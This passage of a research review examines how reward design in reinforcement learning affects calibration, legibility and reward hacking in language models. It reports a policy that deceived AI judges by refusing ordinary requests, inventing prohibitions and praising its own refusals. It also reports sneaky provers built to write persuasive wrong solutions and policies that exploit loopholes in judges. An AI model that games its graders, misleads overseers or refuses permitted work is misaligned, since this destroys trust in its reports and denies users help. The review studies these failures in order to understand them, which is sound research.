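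Both corrections lowered calibration error in Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B while roughly preserving accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the retrained reward model reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with standard training. The standard training prompts didn't request confidence, so this comparison has the same confounder as the RLCR experiment. But Leng and colleagues also trained a policy with the original reward model on the prompts that requested confidence, and the retrained reward model still produced better calibration. That second comparison comes close to changing only the grader, and it shows that practice in stating confidence isn't enough for good calibration when the grader rewards high confidence.

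### Rewarding "I don't know"

The RLCR policy answers every question, so it still made up a winner for the Jerlov Award, though it reported low confidence. *TruthRL* instead uses a reward that encourages the policy to decline when it is likely to be wrong. A correct answer earns +1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering scores higher than declining only if p is above 50%. For comparison, *TruthRL* also trains a policy with a two-valued reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".

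This comparison isolates the effect of the grader better than the RLCR experiment does, because the prompts allowed "I don't know" under both rewards and only the score for that reply changed. Suppose that, in a GRPO group, some responses to a question are wrong and the rest are "I don't know". Under the two-valued reward they all score −1, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Under the three-valued reward, the "I don't know" responses score above the group's average and become more likely. If the group also contains correct answers, and these outnumber the wrong ones, "I don't know" scores below the average and becomes less likely.

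The main test used CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with and without web pages to consult. The table gives the share of questions each policy declined to answer, calculated by subtracting its correct and wrong answers from the total.

| Starting model and set-up | Before training | RLHF | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with web pages | 7.7% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 24.0% |
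| Llama-3.1-8B, without | 15.4% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with web pages | 12.6% | 11.7% | 1.0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 21.3% | 26.0% | 0.2% | 66.4% |

When only correct answers were rewarded, models almost never admitted ignorance in any set-up. For Llama-3.1-8B without web pages, this two-valued reward raised correct answers from 40.1% to 42.8% and wrong ones from 44.5% to 57.2%, or nearly five new errors for each new correct answer. The policies trained with RLHF declined to answer about as often as the starting models or more often, which suggests that this problem is specific to correctness rewards. But *TruthRL* gives little detail about how the RLHF baseline worked, so the comparison with RLHF is less reliable than the one between the two correctness rewards.

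The three-valued reward reduced wrong answers much more than correct ones. With web pages, Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers fell from 60.3% under the two-valued reward to 56.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 39.5% to 19.4%. The paper's truthfulness score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, rose from 20.8 to 37.2. Some of that rise is expected because the three-valued reward trains the model directly on this score. The three-valued reward would lose its advantage if a developer penalized an unanswered question at least 0.7 times as much as a wrong answer.

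The reward for "I don't know" determines how confident the policy should be before it answers. The threshold is 25% when the reward is −0.5 and 75% when it is +0.5. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the Llama policy declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, while wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and 15.8%.

A policy trained with a threshold learns when to answer but not how to state a probability. Damani and colleagues trained a policy with the same three-valued reward on a different scale: 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they then required it to answer and state its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

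The three-valued reward also depends heavily on an accurate verifier. In *TruthRL*'s run with a rule-based verifier instead of a language model, the policy declined about 96% of questions, and the scores imply that it got the rest wrong.

Strict matching could cause this by rejecting correct answers. If the model is correct with probability p and the rule accepts only a fraction m of correct answers, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when p × m is above 0.5. If m is a half or less, that never happens, even on questions the model certainly knows. In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked how many times the singer Lizzo had won the Grammy for Album of the Year, and it answered zero. The reference was a sentence explaining that she had never won but had been nominated twice. The language-model judge accepted the answer, but an exact comparison of the two texts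 would have rejected it.

RLCR is less prone to this problem because an honest answer with any chance of matching the key has a higher expected reward than a deliberately wrong one. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA by exact match without such a collapse. Under a strict verifier, an RLCR policy would instead learn to state the probability that its wording matches the key, which may be well below the probability that its answer is correct.

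There is less evidence from larger models. The RLCR and RL-ARC experiments used models of no more than 8 billion parameters, but *TruthRL* also applied its three-valued reward to Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Wrong answers on CRAG fell from 27.1% to 18.2% for the Qwen model and from 26.4% to 17.3% for the Llama model. Their truthfulness scores rose by 10.9 and 8.5 points, much less than the 31.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B, partly because the larger models made fewer errors to begin with. These figures compare each model before and after training, without comparing it to a model of the same size trained with a two-valued reward, so they don't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training in general.

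## Whether rewarding only correct answers makes solutions harder to check

A reward that depends only on the final answer ignores both the working and the stated confidence. Readers use the working to check an answer, so training could make solutions less legible (harder to check) without lowering the reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's poor readability suggests this may happen, although text that is unpleasant to read can still be easy to check.

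Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tested whether rewarding only correct answers makes solutions harder to check, using models from the GPT-4 family at OpenAI. They trained one policy only to get the right final answer to grade-school mathematics problems, and another to also earn a high score from a much smaller model, the verifier. People then judged solutions from both policies under time pressure.

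### Training for the right answer alone

Both policies started from a model lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text, including proofs written by people. For the correctness-only policy, a program compared each final answer with the answer key, and proximal policy optimization trained the policy on the resulting reward. Accuracy rose strongly, but the solutions grew longer because the policy began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

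The covariance rule suggests that the reward directly causes the repeated attempts. If one attempt at a problem is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over three independent attempts is right about 65% of the time, so solutions with repeated attempts earn more reward on average and become more common. Garbled wording probably earns nothing extra, but a grader that checks only the answer doesn't penalize it.

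In the main human study, 75 people had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and made 15,983 judgments. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably but were slower and less accurate on the correctness-only policy's. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on problems that the policy often got wrong, where checking matters most.

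Part of the decline may come from the choice of problems. Kirchner and colleagues dropped problems for which a model produced only right or only wrong solutions. If they applied this rule to each model separately, the problems left for the more accurate policy were harder, and people would find solutions to them harder to judge even if they were clearly written.

### Training against a weaker verifier

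The second policy was trained as the prover in a prover-verifier game. Its prompt randomly assigned it a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it was supposed to write a solution that the verifier would score highly, but the solution was supposed to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute.

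In each round, the researchers first train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds. Then they train a new prover against that verifier. Only the verifier's training data change from round to round. Incorrect solutions that one verifier scored highly become training examples for the next, so the sneaky prover has to produce different errors. The verifier and prover train on separate halves of the problems.

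The theory behind the game puts two conditions on the prover's reward r(v, q). Here v is the verifier's score, and q is 1 if the solution suits the role (right when helpful, wrong when sneaky) and 0 if it does not:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂,

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

A solution that suits the prover's role thus always earns more reward than one that doesn't, and among suitable solutions, those with higher scores earn more. In the game that Kirchner and colleagues analyze, the verifier commits to its scoring first and the prover then responds as well as possible. They prove that at an equilibrium, the helpful prover is always right, and the verifier accepts all its solutions and rejects every wrong one. If some wrong solution could still earn a high score, the sneaky prover would use it, and a better verifier would then exist. The proof assumes that the prover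 can produce any solution, which no real model can do.

The reward that worked best in practice does not meet the first condition. It is based on the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Solutions that score above average receive this difference as their reward if they suit the role, and the negative of it if they don't. All other solutions receive −1.

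| Solution | Verifier's score relative to average | Correctness-only reward | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high score | +0.6 | 1 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Right, low score | −0.6 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, high score | +0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Wrong, low score | −0.6 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In this example, the helpful prover gets a smaller reward for a correct solution with a low score from the verifier than for an incorrect one with a high score. The researchers designed the reward this way to prioritize convincing the verifier over fitting the prover's role.

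They also tried a reward that fits the theory better, with a flat penalty for every solution that doesn't suit the prover's role. The helpful and sneaky provers soon wrote in such different styles that even a very small classifier could tell them apart. A verifier trained on such solutions can learn to recognise the style and ignore the mathematics. The number of training steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier had risen consistently over the rounds with the other reward, but it did not with this one.

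The verifier's size also matters. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the provers wrote strings of filler phrases. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they may also have chosen poor training settings for these sizes.

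### The legibility tax

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, people judged its solutions as accurately as they judged the starting model's. The test included the helpful prover's wrong solutions, so its mistakes could have become much more deceptive only if people had also become better at judging its other solutions.

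Training for legibility raised accuracy less than training with the correctness-only reward, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the legible policy and 80% for the correctness-only policy. OpenAI reports that the legible policy kept half of the correctness-only policy's improvement, which would place the starting model near 40%.

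| Policy | Approximate accuracy | People's judgments of its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% (implied) | Reliable |
| Correctness-only | 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Legibility-trained | 60% | About as reliable as for the starting model |

It is unclear how much of the 20-point accuracy gap is due to legibility itself. The legibility-trained policy spent half its training in the sneaky role, where wrong answers earn the reward. Both roles share the same parameters, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round. The legibility-trained and correctness-only policies also trained for different lengths of time. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier checkpoint of the correctness-only policy might have been a better compromise, but they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

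Training also produces a sneaky prover, which has its own risks. One problem says that Aliya is 3, that Shawna is three times as old, and that Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that Shawna was 9 but then claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, its multiplication was correct, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and so got 75 for the father's age. A reader who checks only the arithmetic would miss that error. People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but this result comes from a flawed pilot study. Ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the trend.

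The same pilot included provers rewarded only for the verifier's score, with no roles and no answer key. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly over the rounds. A high score from a small model therefore doesn't guarantee that people can check the solution.

### Unconvincing and misleading solutions

A solution that is hard to check can be unconvincing, so that readers reject it although it is correct, or misleading, so that they accept it although it is wrong. The overall error rate does not distinguish these two mistakes. Suppose that readers judge equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and misjudge 20% of each, for an error rate of 20%. The rate doubles to 40% if they start rejecting 60% of the correct solutions, and also if they instead start accepting 60% of the wrong ones.

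The published accuracy figures combine these mistakes, so they don't show that the correctness-only policy misled anyone. Some of the errors may have been reasonable, because the researchers defined correctness by the final answer but asked people to judge the whole solution. Someone who rejected an unintelligible solution that ended in the right number would count as mistaken.

When Wen and colleagues trained on the oracle reward, the reading model's explanations were also unconvincing, but false positives rose little. Much of the difference from Kirchner and colleagues' result could come from how people recorded their doubts. Wen and colleagues let unsure readers withhold approval, whereas Kirchner and colleagues made people choose true or false and told them to guess if time ran out. A wrong solution so obscure that readers have no idea whether it is right would have a false positive rate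 of zero under the first procedure and about 50% under the second.

The programming results are harder to reconcile, because training on the full set of tests made evaluators better calibrated. But in programming, the reward tests the program itself. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program, so a more reliable one gave them better evidence even if they didn't follow the code. In mathematics, the reward covers only the final number, while evaluators had 45 seconds to read everything before it. Correctness rewards seem most likely to make solutions harder to check when people rely on text that the grader ignores.

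### Newer measurements with verifiable rewards

More recent studies use other models instead of human readers, which lets them cover many more tasks. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 separate puzzle and mathematics tasks. To measure whether the written reasoning was sufficient to determine an answer, they deleted the answer from it and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times.

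Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. It generally rose where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, and usually fell where accuracy improved less. On a geometry task, the trained policy wrote out slopes and line equations that another reader could follow. On a matrix task, it became more accurate, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

The answers seem to have depended little on the vague plans. In a second test, the researchers cut the reasoning short at different points and checked whether the policy still favoured the same answer. This measure of how much the answer depends on the reasoning fell on 19 tasks. They then trained the same starting model to answer with no reasoning at all. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, the resulting policy was on average about 5 points more accurate than the one trained to reason. On the others, it was about 18 points less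 accurate. RLVR can therefore improve answers without shaping the text meant to explain them. A grader that ignores the working allows both this failure and the long, repetitive solutions in the OpenAI experiment.

The sufficiency test is stricter than a human reader in one way, because a person normally has the question and may find a plan that refers back to it easier to follow than the score implies. It is more lenient in another way, because reasoning can score well even if it omits steps or leads clearly to a wrong answer.

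Yu and colleagues also changed the grader. They kept the correctness reward and added a second reward for sufficiency:

reward = correctness + sufficiency.

This comparison comes close to changing only the grader, since the tasks and the starting model stayed the same. Sufficiency rose and accuracy remained similar to that of ordinary RLVR, so there was no visible legibility tax. One possible reason is that a right answer keeps its full correctness reward however unclear the reasoning is, whereas the helpful prover's reward could rank such an answer below a wrong one. The gains in sufficiency remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before scoring, which matters because a policy could raise its score by copying the question into its reasoning. No people took part, so it is unknown whether the clearer reasoning helps readers catch errors or makes the errors more persuasive.

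*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 12 finished open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. Weaker models were given progressively longer pieces of each model's reasoning, and the study recorded how often they reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped less, with a correlation of −0.39 that barely changed after adjusting for length. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh out of 12 on helping weaker models. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third on accuracy and first on helping weaker models, so high accuracy doesn't rule out useful reasoning. The models differ in size, data and training method as well as in their graders, so the correlation is weak evidence about correctness rewards.

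### Giving the explanation to a second model

The legibility tax may arise because the model uses the same text to find the answer and to explain it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the two tasks, and Kim and Lee have tried this on a small scale. They first train a solver only for correctness. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work for a weak verifier and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and generates an argument for a different one, which gives the verifier difficult examples to train on.

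The solver and translator were both Llama-2-7B models, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. On 1,024 new problems in school mathematics, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

Accuracy is preserved almost by design, since the translator copies the answer. The comparison with ordinary prover-verifier training may exaggerate the benefit, because the model trained that way had to produce its proof without first reasoning privately. Kim and Lee name this as another possible cause of its low accuracy.

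They did not test legibility on people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but a short, structured translation can still support a wrong answer, and the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems. When the solver is wrong and a faithful translation scores above average, the reward subtracts the verifier's normalised score, which can't exceed about 1.7 in a group of four translations. If the translation scores at or below average, the reward subtracts 2. A convincing translation of a wrong answer therefore always loses less than an unconvincing one, so the translator still has an incentive to make the solver's mistakes look right.

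## Whether a stronger AI judge prevents misleading answers

The verifiers in these legibility experiments were much smaller than today's best models, so they may have failed simply because they were too weak. If so, the remedy for misleading answers is a better judge. A capable language model that works through an answer before scoring it should notice an invented quotation or a skipped step, so the policy would no longer be rewarded for producing them. Unlike a program, it could also grade essays and advice.

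*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this position some support. It compared two judges that check answers against a list of criteria, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger, more expensive gpt-oss-120b. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply, while scores from a more reliable panel of judges improved much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end. But the stronger judge also gave credit for criteria that, according to the panel, the answers did not meet.

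### Judges that reason before scoring

An experiment by Liu and colleagues, published in March 2026, tests the position more directly. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold-standard judge. It scored about 164,000 answers, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for matching its scores.

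The researchers used these judges to train policies from three starting models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps on the shared set of about 117,000 prompts. They then used both the training judge and the gold-standard judge to score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their gold-standard scores fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Adding a KL penalty, at any of four strengths, did not prevent the fall either.

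When policies were trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, their gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, got worse as training went on, though less than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

The sudden improvement came from deceiving the gold-standard judge, not from better answers. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the strongest policy, a Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found the same deception throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, invented a rule prohibiting them, and added text praising the refusal. The gold-standard judge gave these outputs high scores even though its instructions were to look for answers designed to manipulate the score.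 Several attempts to strengthen the instructions also failed to prevent this.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder, more technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, also relied on manipulating the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, almost level with o3 on both.

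These results may not apply equally to all judges and policies. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses that other developers' models lack. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard.

Reasoning before scoring therefore did not stop the policy from deceiving its judge. It led to a deception that also worked on the gold-standard judge, so a developer who used AI judges for both training and evaluation would have seen only improvement. The deception would probably not have worked on people, since someone who asks for an essay and receives a refusal can see that something is wrong, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how often people accepted the answers. By contrast, the arguments in the study by Wen and colleagues persuaded readers who had the passage in front of them.

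### Why agreement did not predict the outcome

Developers commonly evaluate a judge by comparing its scores with trusted scores on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues did this with 738 answers and measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table includes judges from several additional experiments, in which they changed one part of the judge's training or instructions at a time.

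| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Gold-standard scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High, still rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Between low and high effort on average |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High, still rising |
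| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | More severe hacking than at medium effort |

The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet of the two, only the larger judge produced policies that ended with low gold-standard scores. Giving the larger judge rubrics written by the gold-standard model raised its agreement above that of every other judge in the table, but the policies trained with it still scored low.

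Training the judge to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning mattered more. Without that stage, the 4-billion-parameter judge lost less than one point of agreement, but the policies trained with it no longer achieved high gold-standard scores. More reasoning before scoring also generally produced policies with higher gold-standard scores. The judge wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning at low effort, 200 at medium and 980 at high.

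Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that judges benefit from learning the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its scores. But a judge trained to imitate this reasoning may also have learned its weaknesses. A policy that found a way to deceive the trained judge would then often deceive the gold-standard judge too. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it used the same model to train the judges and to measure success.

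Agreement on ordinary answers can also miss a weakness that is rare before training. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns a score of 9, while all the others score 5. A test set of 738 answers would contain, on average, less than one example of the trick, so the trick would barely affect measured agreement. But under the tilting formula with b = 2, the trick's share of answers rises from 0.1% to about 75%.

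### Predicting which weakness a policy will exploit

A useful test must therefore consider what the policy is likely to write as well as what the judge accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this idea with seven judges that decide whether an answer to a mathematics problem matches a reference answer. They studied 14 known kinds of answer that contain no real mathematics but are accepted by some judges. They multiplied each kind's share of the policy's answers by the judge's acceptance rate for that kind, and called the result exposure.

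In 12 of the 36 training runs in the main set, the policy exploited a weakness in the judge. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. A fine-tuned version of one judge was more accurate than the original on the policy's own answers (97.9% against 93.3%, averaged over correct and incorrect answers), but on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

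The covariance rule explains why exposure works and how to improve it. Let p be the share of answers that use a trick, a the judge's acceptance rate for the trick, and q its acceptance rate for all answers. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, the covariance between the trick and the reward is p(a − q). GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives

p(a − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

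Lyu and colleagues derived the same score from the average advantage of an answer that uses the trick. In their core runs, the score separated exploited tricks from unexploited ones with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure and 0.937 for the acceptance rate alone.

For example, suppose a trick appears in 2% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. On hard problems, where the judge accepts about 20% of all answers, the score is +0.02, so training makes the trick more common. On easy problems, where it accepts about 65%, the score is −0.002, because an honest attempt is more likely to earn the reward. In the experiment, policies exploited the judges only on hard problems. A judge that seems safe on easy training data may therefore fail on harder problems.

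The evidence comes from a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and only 19 of 174,760 answers in its natural output contained a trick. The researchers had to add tricks to the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning, and policies without this step never exploited a judge within 300 steps. The method also requires a list of tricks to look for, and an auditor who had never seen the invented rules in the study by Liu and colleagues might not have thought to test for them.

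### AI judges and programs on the same prompts

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared an AI judge directly with a program, which shows whether replacing exact checks with a language model makes a policy worse. In their task, software rules allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the user's role. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to explain each decision by naming the features responsible. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can calculate exactly which features mattered.

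The researchers trained the policy for 150 steps with each of several graders and measured the accuracy of its explanations with the exact program. All runs started from a score of 0.731.

| Grader during training | Final score |
|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.871 (average of two runs) |
| AI judge | 0.865 |
| Program that checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
| Program that accepts unnecessary features | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |

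The AI judge did as well as the exact program and much better than the two incomplete programs. One incomplete program gave full credit when the named features were enough to determine the decision and didn't penalize extra ones, so the policy learned to name almost every feature. The other gave nearly every answer the same reward, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Poor results therefore depended more on what the grader failed to check than on whether it was a program or a language model. *TruthRL* also found a language-model check more useful than a simple rule.

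However, the judge only identified which features an explanation named, and a program then calculated whether those features mattered. The judge did not have to decide whether the explanation was right, a decision that persuasion could have affected. Also, only one run used this judge.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested their graders on pairs of explanations of known quality, including padded ones. The AI judge preferred the worse explanation in 9% of pairs, and the program that accepted unnecessary features did so in about 21%, a rate they call selection error. This test was more informative than the agreement test by Liu and colleagues, possibly because, unlike that test, it deliberately included failures that the policy might learn.

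They summarise the results with a formula: the loss in true score, compared with exact grading, is roughly

k × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal,

where k is 1.81 for graders that score explanations too highly on average and 0.77 for graders that score them too low. The AI judge scored explanations slightly too low, and 83% of its steps had a learning signal, so the formula predicts a loss of about 0.06. The observed loss was 0.006. In a second implementation both values of k were much smaller, but overgenerous graders still did more damage. The formula is therefore a better guide to which graders are risky than to the size of the loss.

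*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared graders including a single AI judge, an AI judge that evaluates a debate between two models, and verifiable rewards. With the single judge, the training reward rose while accuracy fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This ability remained stable with debate. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was much larger with verifiable rewards than with either kind of AI judge.

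Because of this fall in accuracy, a policy may be at its best partway through training. A developer who uses a single judge can't tell when to stop without correct answers for at least some problems.

The type of grader may also affect the kind of reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work and associates verifiable rewards with exploiting explicit rules, and AI judges with sycophancy, self-praise and excessive length. The self-praise in the outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected fits this description.

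### Judges whose scores are probabilities

A judge could be more useful if its scores were calibrated probabilities that an answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a policy with such a judge without giving the judge the correct answers to the training problems.

Their judge is a language model of about 27 billion parameters with an additional output layer that assigns probabilities to a list of options. It processes a problem and an answer and estimates the probability p that the answer is correct. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then adjust the estimate:

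reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.036 · log(p / (1 − p)) − 0.556))).

This turns an initial estimate of 0.80 into a reward of about 0.71, and 0.50 into about 0.36. The researchers chose the two constants by comparing the judge's estimates with the true results for 1,024 mathematics answers from other models. They kept the constants fixed throughout training.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 mathematics problems for 100 steps, changing only the reward. One comparison used a judge with the same underlying language model, prompt and adjustment procedure, but its probabilities came from the model's ordinary next-word predictions. Another used random rewards. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems kept out of training, and the judges' calibration error (ECE) on the policy's answers during training.

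| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | Judge's ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

Training with the calibrated judge worked about as well as training with the answer key. The average reward the judge gave never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign of reward hacking. The policies trained with the calibrated and ordinary judges did not differ in accuracy by a statistically significant amount, so the experiment doesn't show that better calibration produces a better policy.

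Another reason to doubt that adjusting the scores makes much difference is that the adjustment changes only the size of the gap between two answers' scores, never which answer scores higher. Any benefit to the policy would more likely come from the new output layer, which made the judge better at ranking answers. In groups of eight answers with exactly one correct, the calibrated judge gave the correct answer the highest score 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge.

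Calibration was worse when the researchers trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy usually failed and gave partial credit for the solution steps before the first error. The judge's average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. After 50 training steps, the policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained on the same problems with the answer key, but the difference was not statistically significant.

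A change in the proportion of correct answers can cause this kind of overconfidence. About 36% of the mathematics answers used to adjust the judge were correct. Suppose that, among those answers, a score of 0.50 meant a 50% chance of being right. If only 17% of answers are correct and the judge is just as good at telling correct from incorrect answers, the same score means a chance of about 27%. The reverse effect may explain why the judge was slightly underconfident on the full training set, where the policy was right much more often. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest readjusting the judge with about 100 labelled answers to hard problems.

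Even a well-calibrated judge can reward misleading answers. If ten answers each receive a score of 0.7 and seven are correct, the judge is calibrated, but the three wrong answers get the same reward as the right ones. If all three use the same persuasive error and most other answers score lower, training will make that error more common. The judge will then lose its calibration, because a growing share of the answers it scores at 0.7 will be wrong.

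Agnihotri and Kapoor's run may have been too short for a deceptive strategy to develop. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, one took hold only after several hundred steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor also used only one run per reward and tested only mathematics. They trained a small policy with a much larger judge from their own company, FuturixAI, and a policy closer to the judge in ability could be harder to grade.

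### Solving the problem before seeing the answer

A judge's method of reasoning may matter more than the amount of reasoning it does. If the judge starts from the policy's answer, a persuasive argument can lead it to the wrong conclusion. Solving the problem alone first gives it an independent result to compare with the policy's answer.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using Gemma-3-12B as both the policy and a judge with no reference answer. In three of five runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share that were actually correct did not change significantly. In those runs, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers before training and 75–82% afterwards. Wen and colleagues found a similar rise in the false positive rate of human evaluators.

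The wrong answers also misled Qwen3-4B, a judge that was not used in training. When it assessed each answer directly, it accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from two of the affected runs. When it had to write its own final solution before seeing the same answers, it accepted 0.5% and 1%, or one and two answers out of 196. The model and the answers were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the judging procedure.

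This safeguard works only if the judge can solve the problem, which is much easier for school mathematics than for a research question or a request for advice. The comparison also used answers from policies trained against a judge that did not solve the problem first. A policy trained against a judge that did might learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

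## The case that the starting model and training set-up matter more than the grader

Researchers who work on better graders assume that a better reward produces a better policy. Sceptics reply that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model already learned in pre-training, so what any grader can achieve depends on the starting model. They add that practical choices, such as prompt format or run length, can matter more than the choice of grader. Their most striking evidence comes from experiments in which a model improved even though its rewards were random.

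### True, false and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using GRPO and five different rules for giving a reward of 1. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The table shows the gains after 300 steps.

| Reward of 1 if the answer | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Is correct | +29.1 |
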